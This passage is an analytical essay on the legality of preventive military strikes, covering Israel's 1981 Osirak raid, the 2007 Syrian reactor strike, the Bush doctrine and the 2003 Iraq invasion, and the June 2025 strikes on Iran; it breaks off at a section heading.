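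Reiter gives a different account of the years before 1981. He treats Osirak as part of an existing quest for a bomb and reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build one. His source for the order is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose reliability is in serious doubt. Saddam's son-in-law called Hamza a "professional liar", and a former co-author came to think that he exaggerated. But Reiter agrees that the raid strengthened Saddam's commitment to getting a bomb. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel.

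The figures usually cited for this growth come from Reiter, who writes that the programme expanded from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. These numbers are suspiciously round, and he does not say which years the spending covers. The raid also cannot account for all of the increase, since Iraq was at war with Iran until 1988 and had other reasons to want a bomb. The figures suggest that the programme grew enormously, but they do not measure how much of that growth Israel caused.

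The best-argued case for the raid is Jeremy Tamsett's, published in 2004. Tamsett argues that Israel forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, where supply and engineering problems held it back, so Saddam had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. After the war, inspections and sanctions kept him from getting one. On this view, a delay of a few years was decisive. American officials have shared this view. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the war, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the job easier.

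Tamsett is right that Iraq lost its only large reactor, since France never rebuilt Osirak, but he is less convincing on how much that loss mattered. He assumed that Osirak could make 25 kg of plutonium a year, about three times the Israeli estimate. Reiter also answers that Iraq was making progress with enrichment. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to enrich it, and secret plans for 1,000 more. Jafar expected them to be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb. In 1991 its engineers had still not solved other problems, such as shaping the explosives that set off a bomb, which they would probably also have faced with plutonium from Osirak.

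Both sides can therefore explain why Iraq had no bomb in 1991. If Tamsett is right, the raid prevented one, and if Reiter is right, Iraq would not have had one anyway. Iraqi records can show what Saddam ordered after the raid, but they cannot show what would have happened without it. Three unknowns matter most:

- Nobody knows whether France would have insisted on the safer fuel. Iraq had refused it once, and France had given way.
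- Inspectors might have caught Iraq diverting plutonium, as Reiter expects, but Saddam might then have started a secret programme anyway, only later.
- The programme ended in 1991 because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost a war. A delay that looks decisive in hindsight might have achieved little if he had stayed at home.

The evidence that the raid made Saddam more determined to build a bomb is fairly strong, because it rests on what he did within months. It is much less certain whether the raid brought him closer to having one. Israel's leaders could not have known in 1981 that another war would interrupt the programme ten years later, so that war cannot be part of their justification for the raid.

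### The strike on Syria's reactor in 2007

The Syrian reactor was a clearer case of a secret weapons project. It stood in a plain, undefended building near the Euphrates that had appeared in Western satellite images for years without causing much concern. *Seeking the Bomb*, a study by the political scientist Vipin Narang, describes how Israeli agents copied files from the laptop of the head of Syria's atomic energy agency in March 2007. The files showed that the building hid a copy of North Korea's Yongbyon reactor, a gas-graphite reactor of the type Iraq had once wanted from France.

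Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor, but Bush declined. According to his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, Bush thought the mission would be easy but feared that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed the building in September 2007. It did not report the strike to the Security Council under Article 51, and did not admit responsibility until 2018. Syria levelled the site within weeks and insisted that the building had been military, with no nuclear purpose.

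In June 2008 IAEA inspectors examined what was left and found graphite, stainless steel and particles of chemically processed uranium. Syria said the uranium had come from Israel's missiles, but the agency thought this unlikely. The building's dimensions matched those of the Yongbyon reactor, and pipes from the river could have cooled a reactor of that size but would have had no use in a missile store. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The agency's board then reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

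Syria had broken its obligations, whereas in 1981 the inspectors had vouched for Iraq. This made Israel's suspicion much better founded, but it did not make a Syrian attack imminent. The reactor was not yet operational, and as far as the agency knew it contained no nuclear material. Israel's claim of necessity would also have been open to challenge, because inspectors could have demanded access while the building was still standing. The IAEA regretted that nobody had given it the information in time and that "force was used" before it could establish the facts. Given how little Syria cooperated afterwards, it might have refused inspectors access and finished the reactor, but no one tried inspection first.

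Few leaders condemned Israel's September 2007 strike on Syria, and some observers concluded that governments secretly welcomed it. But their silence is not clear evidence that they accepted such strikes as lawful. The International Law Commission stated in 2018 that a failure to react over time may be evidence that states accept a practice as law, provided that they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Neither condition clearly held at the time. Israel had not admitted the strike or claimed any right to carry it out, Syria denied that it had lost a reactor, and the United States did not publish its evidence until April 2008.

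Governments' silence after Israel's 2007 strike on Syria is weak evidence of a new rule permitting preventive strikes, especially beside the Security Council's explicit and unanimous condemnation of the 1981 strike on Iraq. Supporters of a broader right of self-defence can reply that governments knew the facts well enough by 2008, and certainly by 2011, and still did not object. That shows they tolerated the strike, but not that they believed it was lawful. They may have stayed silent because they disliked Syria, wanted good relations with Israel or were relieved that the reactor was gone, and Israel had offered no legal argument for them to accept. Their silence does suggest that a state can avoid most of the political consequences of a preventive strike by keeping quiet about it.

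### What the wider record of attacks shows

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) looks for patterns in every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. This period includes the strike on Osirak but ends before the one on Syria. The abandoned plans include President Kennedy's, in the early 1960s, to attack China's programme, and a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta that Indira Gandhi approved in the 1980s before India called it off.

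They then tested statistically which factors made an attack, or serious thought of one, more likely. Three stood out:

- The two states had a history of violent conflict.
- The country with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic.
- The two governments had sharply different foreign policy interests.

The effect of violent conflict was nearly three times its standard error (2.845 against 1.006), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. According to FORRT's online collection of replications, other researchers obtained the same figure from the original data and code for *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. That confirms the calculation, but not the choice of cases or the explanation. The data omit plans that never came to light, and most of the attacks took place during wars already under way.

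The study also found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held states back. This suggests that law may do little to restrain preventive strikes, but individual cases qualify the result. Indian officials decided against bombing Kahuta partly because they expected international condemnation, and Bush's fear of "blowback" was partly about acting without a public justification. With so few attacks to study, a statistical test could easily miss an effect of this size.

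In a companion study of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, the same authors found that the peacetime raids on Iraq and Syria caused modest delays and that wartime attacks were less effective. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, a summary for general readers, explain that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 had concentrated their facilities in one place. In 1991 the United States and its allies could not bomb many of Iraq's plants because they did not know where they were.

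In a policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer hypothesises that whether an attack backfires depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A country at the start of nuclear research may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. One that can already produce its own bomb material has the experts to rebuild quickly, and an attack may persuade its leaders that they need a deterrent. Iraq in 1981 does not fit this pattern well. It was nowhere near producing its own material, yet the raid led it to step up its nuclear efforts, which suggests that a leader's reaction can matter as much as the state of his programme.

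Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that the attacks that delayed a nuclear programme came well before any nuclear threat was imminent, when international law gives such attacks the least support. A government that waits for an imminent threat will have a better legal case, but by then the programme may be too large and too well hidden for an air raid to stop.

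## The Bush doctrine and the invasion of Iraq

In September 2002 the US government announced that it would act against hostile states and terrorists before they could use weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Six months later American, British and Australian forces invaded Iraq. The doctrine explains much of the American thinking behind the war, but the US and British governments made a different legal argument. They told the Security Council that it had already authorised force in 1990, and did not defend the invasion in law as a preventive strike.

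### The argument of the 2002 strategy

The doctrine comes from President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy, in a chapter titled *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends* (White House). The argument runs as follows:

1. Deterrence no longer works. The Soviet Union was cautious and treated nuclear weapons as a last resort, so the threat of retaliation restrained it. Leaders of "rogue states" such as Iraq and North Korea take more risks and see these weapons as useful for intimidation. Terrorists are willing to die and have no territory to retaliate against.
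2. Nobody can expect a warning. Lawyers used to allow pre-emption against an imminent threat, which usually meant armies, navies and air forces visibly preparing to attack. The new enemies would use weapons that they can hide, deliver covertly and use without notice.
3. The United States must therefore "adapt the concept of imminent threat". The greater the danger, the stronger the case for acting first, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

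The claim about deterrence is far more convincing for terrorists than for states. A state has an army and cities that retaliation could destroy, and leaders who want to stay in power. The administration wrote that rogue states might use these weapons to blackmail the United States into tolerating their aggression. A leader who plans such blackmail is weighing costs and benefits, so the threat of retaliation would probably influence him. The administration extended the argument to states by relying on the fear that a state would give its weapons to terrorists.

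The point about warning is stronger. Visible mobilisation is one kind of evidence that an attack is imminent, and if new weapons leave no such evidence, lawyers can reasonably accept other kinds, such as intercepted orders. But the administration also wanted to change what a state must prove. Uncertainty about "time and place" could mean that a group has decided to attack but nobody knows when or where. It could also cover a government that has not decided to attack, and force against that government is preventive.

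The chapter uses "pre-emptive" for both. Its legal passage begins with armies preparing to attack, which is the ordinary sense of pre-emption, and ends with a promise to "act preemptively" in order to "forestall or prevent" hostile acts. Earlier, the chapter gives the aim as stopping rogue states "before they are able to threaten or use" these weapons. A state that cannot yet threaten to use a weapon is not about to attack with it. The chapter's "emerging threats" and dangers that "gather" are not imminent attacks either. Calling all this pre-emption gave a new and much broader claim some of the respectability of an older one.

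The administration warned other nations not to use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression, and it promised better intelligence and consultation with allies. But it offered no test for telling a pretext from a genuine case, and it left the decision to the state that wanted to strike.

Even Britain did not endorse the doctrine. Replying for the government to a question about it in the House of Lords, Symons (2002) backed pre-emptive force only "where an attack is imminent". She said this right applied equally to threats from terrorists and WMD. She was describing anticipatory self-defence against new weapons, which is much narrower than the American claim. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the Bush administration nevertheless kept the doctrine in its next strategy, in March 2006.

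### Why the legal case rested on old resolutions

In secret advice dated 7 March 2003, the British Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, told Prime Minister Tony Blair why self-defence would not justify the war. The Guardian later published the advice as *Full text* (Goldsmith 2005). Goldsmith accepted force against an imminent attack, and he thought the meaning of "imminent" might vary where the danger was nuclear or came from terrorists whom a state was sheltering. But he wrote that "there must be some degree of imminence". He understood the American doctrine to go further than that, and he did not believe that such a doctrine existed in international law.

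He took the same position in public. In April 2004, he told the House of Lords that the law does not permit a pre-emptive strike against "a threat that is more remote" (Hansard, 2004). But he thought a state could act on evidence of imminent terrorist attacks without knowing where they would take place. He added that the government had never justified the Iraq war as pre-emptive self-defence.

A self-defence claim would have needed evidence that Iraq was about to attack someone. Security Council authorisation needs no such evidence, so the two governments looked for it in the Council's past decisions. Goldsmith (2003) set out the resulting "revival argument" in a written answer to Parliament:

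- In 1990 Resolution 678 authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the area.
- In 1991 Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire, which required Iraq to give up its WMD. It suspended the authority to use force but did not end it.
- A material breach of those terms, meaning a sufficiently serious one, revives the authority.
- In November 2002 Resolution 1441 found Iraq in material breach and gave it "a final opportunity" to comply. The Council decided that any failure to cooperate fully would be a further material breach.
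- Iraq failed to cooperate fully, so the authority of 1990 revived.

The American ambassador to the UN, John Negroponte, made the same case in his *Letter dated 20 March 2003 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations 2003). He mentioned defending the United States in a single sentence near the end. His British colleague, Greenstock (2003), relied only on Iraq's disarmament obligations in a letter of the same title and date.

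The politicians gave broader reasons. RFE/RL's *Bush Gives Iraqi President 48 Hours to Leave or Face 'Military Conflict'* reports that on 17 March Bush claimed a "sovereign authority to use force" for American security and warned that Iraq might someday arm terrorists. In a March 2004 speech published by the Acronym Institute, Blair also said that terrorism and WMD would eventually come together unless governments acted, yet he insisted that Britain had gone to war to enforce UN resolutions. Both leaders had a preventive motive but used a legal argument that did not depend on it.

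### Who decided that Iraq was in breach

The revival argument had some support in practice. The United States and Britain had relied on it when they bombed Iraq in January 1993 and December 1998, and the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, said at the time that the Council had given the 1993 raid a mandate. But Goldsmith conceded in his advice that few academic lawyers accepted the argument.

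It was also unclear who had to determine whether Iraq had breached the ceasefire. American lawyers treated a breach as an objective fact that any state could establish for itself, but Goldsmith knew of no other government that agreed. Britain had always held that the Security Council had to decide, because it had set the ceasefire's terms.

Resolution 1441 left open whether the use of force required a further Council decision or only a discussion. If Iraq failed to cooperate, the Council was to meet and "consider the situation". Goldsmith weighed the two readings in the later paragraphs of his advice, transcribed in *The Attorney-General's advice of 7 March*. France and Russia had tried and failed to make the text require a further decision, which suggests that a discussion was enough. But on that reading, war could go ahead even if an overwhelming majority of the Council opposed it. When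 the Council adopted the resolution, Mexico and Ireland said that force would need another decision, and only the United States said explicitly that it would not.

Goldsmith concluded that a further resolution was the "safest legal course". He accepted that a "reasonable case" could be made for war without one, but only with hard evidence that Iraq was not cooperating, and he thought a court might well reject that case. He also warned that regime change could not be the objective of the war, though removing Saddam Hussein might be lawful if disarmament required it.

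Ten days later his written answer to Parliament contained none of these doubts. The Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, part of Britain's official investigation of the war, traces the change. In November 2002 Goldsmith had been "not at all optimistic" about the legal position without a second resolution. After 7 March, the head of the armed forces and a senior government lawyer asked him to say clearly whether the war would be lawful. On 13 March he decided that the "better view" was that it would be. The Cabinet received his short public answer but not the advice that set out both sides.

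Goldsmith's view still depended on whether Iraq had committed further breaches, so on 14 March his office asked Blair to confirm that it had. Blair's office replied the next day that this was his "unequivocal view". On 6 March Blair had told the Cabinet that it was for the Security Council to determine whether Iraq was cooperating fully. Relying on the Council should have avoided the usual objection to anticipatory self-defence, that the state wanting to strike judges its own case, but in the end the Prime Minister of one of the invading states made the finding.

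Other governments wanted the Security Council to keep control. *Letter dated 15 March 2003 from the Permanent Representative of Germany* (Pleuger, 2003) conveyed a joint declaration to the Council in which France, Russia and Germany shared the goal of disarming Iraq and pointed to the unprecedented inspections that Resolution 1441 had created. Britain, the United States and Spain had proposed a resolution giving Iraq until 17 March, but they abandoned the vote that day. Greenstock blamed a threatened veto by one country, which was France, according to *U.S., U.K., Spain Will Not Call for U.N. Security Council Vote* (Aita, 2003). The Iraq Inquiry's account shows that earlier in March the sponsors had also lacked the nine votes they needed.

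### What the agencies believed and what Iraq had

American intelligence agencies had given their view in a secret estimate of October 2002, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, led by the former UN inspector Charles Duelfer, searched the country and interviewed captured officials. It published its findings in 2004, beginning with the chapter *Regime Strategic Intent*.

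| Subject | The estimate of October 2002 | The Iraq Survey Group in 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | Most agencies thought that Iraq had restarted its programme and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Saddam ended the programme in 1991, and the group found no concerted effort to restart it |
| Chemical | Iraq was producing again and probably held 100 to 500 tonnes of agents | Iraq destroyed its hidden stockpile in 1991, and no credible evidence showed new production |
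| Biological | Every key part of the programme was active, and most were larger than before the 1991 war | Iraq abandoned the programme in late 1995, and the group found no direct evidence of a new one after 1996 |
| Missiles | Iraq was exceeding the UN's range limit and probably hiding up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles | Iraq was designing missiles beyond the limit, but the group found no evidence of hidden Scuds |

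The analysts were right about the missile ranges and about Saddam's ambitions. He hoped to rebuild his WMD once the UN lifted its sanctions, though he had no written plan and his main concern was Iran. But the analysts were wrong to claim, with high confidence, that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons.

The State Department's intelligence bureau had dissented, finding no compelling case that Iraq had a coherent nuclear weapons programme. Most agencies believed that Iraq wanted a batch of aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but the bureau and experts at the Department of Energy judged the tubes unsuitable, and the bureau thought they were much more likely to be for artillery rockets. It also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

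The US government's public assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes was more confident than its classified one. *Primary Differences in the Key Judgments of the Classified National Intelligence Estimate*, a comparison by a US Senate committee, shows that the classified estimate opened with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its programmes, while the CIA's public paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), began with "Iraq has continued". The classified estimate also judged that analysts were seeing only a portion of Iraq's efforts, but the public paper stated as fact that Baghdad was hiding large portions of them.

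That judgement had some basis, because Iraq had deceived inspectors on a large scale before and after the 1991 war. It had also destroyed many of its weapons in secret, so it could not later prove they were gone. But once analysts treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment, a suspect state has almost no way to clear itself, because they will take an empty warehouse as confirmation just as they would take weapons.

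Easily hidden weapons create a serious problem for the 2002 strategy. The administration argued that they make it dangerous to wait for proof, but the easier a weapon is to hide, the harder it is to tell a hidden weapon from one that does not exist. A policy of striking without clear proof will therefore lead to strikes on projects that would never have led to an attack, and there will be more of these mistaken strikes if few suspects intend to attack.

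The evidence about Saddam's intentions was weaker still. The agencies had low confidence in their ability to say when he would use WMD. They thought he was holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States because he feared giving Washington a stronger reason for war, but would probably attempt them if he believed his regime was about to fall. Deterrence therefore seemed to be working, and an invasion was most likely to make it fail.

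In Britain, Blair claimed that Saddam could use WMD within 45 minutes of an order. The Independent notes that the claim rested on intelligence that was later withdrawn. Even if it had been true, the claim was only about how fast Iraq could carry out an order, and nobody had evidence that Saddam planned to give one.

A state can be wrong about an attack in good faith, so the mistaken intelligence did not by itself make the war unlawful. The self-defence argument would have failed even if the whole estimate had been correct, because the estimate identified no coming attack. The revival argument, however, still had some force after no weapons were found, because it depended on whether Iraq had cooperated. In 2004 Goldsmith told the Lords that the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, had documented 29 Iraqi failures. Lord Rea asked him why Britain had attacked when Blix was only halfway through his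 work.

Inspections were a way to reduce uncertainty about Iraq's weapons without a war. Duelfer told reporters, according to PBS (2004), that Iraq's readmission of inspectors was a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles. The invading governments could reply that inspectors might search for years without proving that Iraq had no banned weapons, and that support for sanctions was fading. The Survey Group found that Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months, but this was a much stronger argument for keeping inspectors in the country than for invading it.

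### The High-level Panel's answer

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said in 2003 that critics of unilateral force must also address the fears behind it. That November, he appointed the sixteen-member High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change. *High-level panel named by Annan proposes far-reaching changes to bolster UN*, from UN News, describes the panel's year of deliberations.

The United Nations panel held that a state facing an imminent attack may defend itself without asking the Council, within the usual limits of necessity and proportionality. If the threat is not imminent, the state should take its evidence to the Council, which can authorise preventive force. The panel wanted no change to Article 51. It shared the Bush administration's fear of terrorists and irresponsible states with WMD, and urged the Council to act earlier and more decisively than it had in the past, but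 it disagreed with the administration that a state could decide on preventive force by itself.

*A More Secure World*, the 2004 report of a UN high-level panel, gives two reasons why states should not take preventive military action without Security Council approval. First, if a threat is not imminent, there is "by definition" time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and to consider force again later. Second, "allowing one to so act is to allow all", and too many states see potential threats around them for the world to let each act alone.

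The second reason is stronger. Although a distant attack leaves time, a state may lose its last chance to prevent it long before it comes. This problem motivates the last-window reading of imminence. Iraq was not such a case, because inspectors were working there and American and British aircraft had been able to bomb it whenever their governments chose.

The Panel also proposed that the Council should ask five questions before authorising force:

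- Is the threatened harm clear and serious enough to justify force?
- Is the main purpose to stop that threat?
- Has the Council explored every non-military option, and are there reasonable grounds for thinking that the others will fail?
- Is the proposed force the minimum necessary in scale, duration and intensity?
- Is there a reasonable chance of success, without consequences likely to be worse than those of doing nothing?

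The questions do not decide whether force is legal, because the Council can authorise it in any case. They concern whether it *should*.

The case for invading Iraq did poorly on most of these tests, even judged by what governments knew in March 2003. The harm would have been serious if Iraq had the weapons and meant to use them, but intelligence agencies were unsure of its intentions. Britain's stated purpose was disarmament, but Bush's ultimatum demanded that Saddam and his sons leave the country, which meant a new government. Bush could have argued that Iraq would never disarm under Saddam, but the inspections were the obvious way to find out whether that was true.

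The case for invasion was weakest on the requirement that force be a last resort. UN inspectors had begun supervising the destruction of Iraq's banned Al Samud II missiles early that month, and the work was unfinished when they had to withdraw. Supporters of the invasion had a better argument about the scale of force than critics usually allow. The intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had largely rebuilt the missile and biological facilities damaged by the 1998 bombing, so more air strikes might have achieved little. But more inspections, backed by the threat of force, would have been a smaller step than conquering the country.

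An invasion was very likely to remove Saddam, but it was much less certain to make the world safer, because the intelligence agencies had warned that he might use WMD, or even help al-Qaeda use them, if he was about to lose power. In hindsight the balance of benefit and risk is worse, because Iraq had no WMD to remove.

### When a veto blocks the Council

The obvious objection to sending distant threats to the Security Council is that a permanent member can veto action. The Iraq Inquiry found that Blair told Bush on 5 March 2003 that British participation would still be politically and legally acceptable if nine members voted for the new resolution and France vetoed it. Goldsmith's advice two days later did not support this position. The Charter does not require a veto to be reasonable, so a state cannot ignore one by calling it unreasonable.

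In its reply to states that want to bypass the Council, the High-level Panel admitted that the Council's decisions had often been inconsistent and unpersuasive, and that some states would always feel obliged to protect their citizens without it. The reply did not mention the veto. The Panel proposed reforming the Council from within instead of looking for another source of authority. In the meantime, a state that fails to persuade the Council can still use diplomacy, deterrence and containment, and can ask again.

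This is a good answer for Iraq. The sponsors never put their final draft to a vote, so they cannot show that a veto alone defeated it, and no one has since identified much that they would have lost by waiting. The answer is much less satisfying when the dangerous project belongs to a permanent member, which can veto action against itself. The threatened state then has only the alternatives to force that the Panel listed, and these will protect it only if they still work after its rival has finished the weapon.

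## The June 2025 strikes on Iran and the last-window reading of imminence

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing nuclear sites, missile bases and military commanders in Iran. On 22 June the United States bombed three of the nuclear sites. Iran did not have a nuclear weapon, and Israel told the Security Council that it had taken the last chance to stop Iran from getting one. Israel was using the language of the last-window reading of imminence, which lawyers had developed since 2003 and governments had used mainly to justify strikes on terrorists.

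### How imminence came to mean more than time

Michael Schmitt, an American law professor, proposed a last-window test in 2003, after the September 11 attacks and the Bush strategy. He restated it three days after Israel's first strikes, in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). On his version a state may strike first only if three things are true:

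- The attacker has irrevocably committed itself to an attack that is almost certain to come.
- It has the capability to carry out the attack.
- This is the victim's last chance to defend itself effectively.

If any of these is missing, Schmitt classes the strike as preventive. His test requires near certainty that the attack is coming, but no longer requires it to be close in time.

The Chatham House principles of 2005 also allowed force only at the last chance to avert an attack. Wilmshurst added factors for judging whether an attack is imminent, including the victim's geography, the attacker's record of past attacks, and whether the attacker has a weapon of mass destruction or only the parts for one. Having such a weapon without hostile intent does not give other states a right to attack. But Wilmshurst would let a threatened state consider how hard it is to read another government's intent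 and how catastrophic a mistake could be.

In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles informed by talks among officials from several states with experience of such operations. The eighth lists five factors for judging imminence:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
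- the likely scale of the attack and the harm it would do if nobody acted
- whether there will be other chances to act effectively with less harm to bystanders

Bethlehem did not present the list as complete. Like Goldsmith, he thought a state could call an attack imminent without knowing where it would happen, provided it had a reasonable and objective basis for expecting one.

Governments took up these ideas. Eric Holder, the US Attorney General, spoke in 2012 of the "relevant window of opportunity" for acting against an individual who threatened the United States. Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, endorsed Bethlehem's factors in April 2016. The British Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, adopted them in January 2017 in *Attorney General’s speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*, and said Britain asks whether this could be "our last clear opportunity to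 take action". His Australian counterpart, George Brandis, did the same that April, though the University of Queensland's *Developments in international law* stresses that he kept the requirement of imminence.

Bethlehem and Wright were writing about attacks by armed groups, so their factors are awkward to apply to a state's weapons programme. A terrorist cell usually exists to attack, so evidence that it is arming itself is also evidence that it intends to attack. But a government may want a nuclear weapon for deterrence, prestige or bargaining. Wright insisted that Britain did not claim a right to use force to stop a threat from materialising. Even so, *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"*, published by Just Security, complained that he had conflated two very different readings of imminence and made the British position less clear.

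A more basic objection is that these factors only restate necessity, which Oakley would openly make the test instead of imminence. A government would then no longer have to prove imminence as well as necessity. O’Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against ‘imminent’ armed attacks*, agrees that this "contextual imminence" is a stand-in for necessity, and doubts that it is yet customary law. But he thinks it would still restrain states, because force would have to be the only reasonable means of stopping an attack that the state had positively identified. A latent threat, however grave, would not justify force.

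### Twelve days of war and two letters

Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme. According to an article in JUSTICE (2026), a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, and later attempts to negotiate new terms failed. New talks began in April 2025. By then Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far above what power stations need and a short technical step from the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons.

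Israel's first wave on 13 June involved about 200 aircraft, along with drones launched from secret bases inside Iran. It hit nuclear facilities, missile stores and airfields, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran answered with missiles and drones, some of which struck Israeli cities. On 22 June American aircraft bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The next day Iran fired at an American base in Qatar without hurting anyone, and the fighting ended on 24 June. One Iranian organisation counted at least 263 civilians killed by Israeli strikes up to 19 June, and Israel counted 24 civilians killed by Iranian strikes up to 17 June.

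Israeli officials first described the campaign in words that mean different things in law. The army called it "preemptive". According to the June 2025 article *Are Israel’s actions in Iran illegal?*, Israel's ambassador to the UN, Danny Danon, told the Security Council that it was a "preventative strike".

On 17 June Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, set out the case in a letter that Danon passed to the Council, *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025). Sa'ar claimed that Iran had greatly accelerated secret work on a nuclear weapon, that further attacks by Iran and its allies were imminent, and that the two countries were already in an "ongoing armed conflict". He described the operation as a last resort after diplomacy had failed, and as "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons".

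That last phrase departs from Schmitt's test. Schmitt asks whether a state is about to lose its last chance to defend itself against an attack, whereas Sa'ar wrote of the last chance to stop a rival from acquiring a weapon. A state could lose that chance and still have years in which to deter an attack or negotiate.

Sa'ar did not mention Article 51. Xu (2025), in *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain*, takes Israel's failure to invoke the article at the outset as a sign that Israel knew it was not responding to an armed attack. Xu reads too much into the omission, because Israel had also left Article 51 out of its letters after Iran's missile attacks in 2024, when it plainly had been attacked.

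The American chargé d'affaires, Dorothy Shea, invoked Article 51 in her report to the Security Council, the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2025). She described the American strikes as collective self-defence of Israel and as a way to advance "vital United States interests". She wrote that the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, that peaceful measures were exhausted, and that it would be catastrophically dangerous to assume that Iran would never use a bomb. She did not claim that an Iranian attack was imminent. She mentioned close coordination with Israel but no Israeli request for help. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice had made the lack of a timely request one of its grounds against the United States.

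On the day of the first strikes, Iran had already complained to the Council about an "unlawful act of aggression" against cities and peaceful nuclear facilities (Iravani, 2025, *Letter dated 13 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative*).

### Had Iran the capability?

Nobody claimed in June 2025 that Iran had a nuclear weapon. In March the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had said that American agencies still believed Iran was not building one and that its Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. But she also said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and that open talk of a bomb was probably encouraging supporters of building one inside the government.

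On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The finding was serious. It meant the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material to weapons, though it did not establish that Iran had done so.

Israel claimed to know more. Media reports said that Israeli intelligence had found Iran making final preparations to test the assembly of a weapon under cover of the talks with Washington. If so, Gabbard's assessment was out of date. But *Airstrikes on Iran*, a report for the International Bar Association, says that Israel had still disclosed little of this evidence by late July (Mekay, 2025).

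Schmitt would treat an attacker as capable if it is likely to acquire the weapon soon. Iran could assemble a bomb quickly and in secret, then store it too deep underground for Israel to reach, so if Israel waited for a finished weapon, it might be too late to strike. Schmitt's approach is reasonable, but it removes the Chatham House principles' distinction between having a weapon and having the parts for one. Any state with enrichment plants and a large stock of uranium might then count as capable of a nuclear attack, so the case for striking it would depend heavily on the evidence about its intentions.

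### Had Iran decided to attack?

Most of the public evidence of a decision consisted of speeches. In May 2025 Khamenei called Israel a cancerous tumour that must and would be eradicated, and he had made similar statements for a quarter of a century. Schmitt thinks it "not unreasonable" for Israel to believe such threats when Iran also seemed to be acquiring the means to carry them out. He argues that if a speaker's meaning is in doubt, the speaker should bear the risk of a mistake, especially when the listener's survival is at stake.

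Adil Ahmad Haque, another American law professor, rejects this in Just Security's *Indefensible* (2025). Israel has dozens of nuclear weapons and would use them if Iran attacked it with one, so an Iranian nuclear attack would be suicidal. He writes that experts on Iran agree its leaders care most about the survival of the regime and the nation. He also points out that Khamenei's statement mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor military action.

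Defenders of the strikes doubt that deterrence would work on leaders with such beliefs. According to one article in the same issue of JUSTICE, Israel was entitled to assume that Iran would fire a nuclear warhead as soon as it had produced one. Nobody can prove how Iran's leaders would have behaved with a bomb, but the evidence offered for that assumption clearly falls short. Iran had been hostile to Israel since 1979 and had fought it mostly through allies, which suggests that its government wanted to hurt Israel without risking its own destruction.

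Schmitt's 2003 standard was also much stricter than the one he applied in 2025. It required an attack to be almost certain and the attacker to be irrevocably committed to it, whereas in 2025 he asked whether it was unreasonable for Israel to expect an attack. If the American assessment was right, Iran's leaders had not yet decided to build a weapon, so they can hardly have been irrevocably committed to using one.

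Sa'ar's letter also described a danger from conventional missiles. Iran's capability was not in doubt, since it had fired hundreds of them at Israel in April and October 2024. In February 2025 an Iranian general had threatened a third attack "at the right time", and Danon said that Israel had indications of a coming attack on several fronts. With good evidence of such a plan, Israel could have made a fair case for destroying missiles and launchers even under a traditional test of imminence, but it published no such evidence. Haque adds that the 2024 attacks were reprisals for particular Israeli operations, so they did not show that another attack was coming. A planned missile attack would also not explain why Israel bombed enrichment plants, which Iran did not need for a conventional strike.

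### Was this the last chance?

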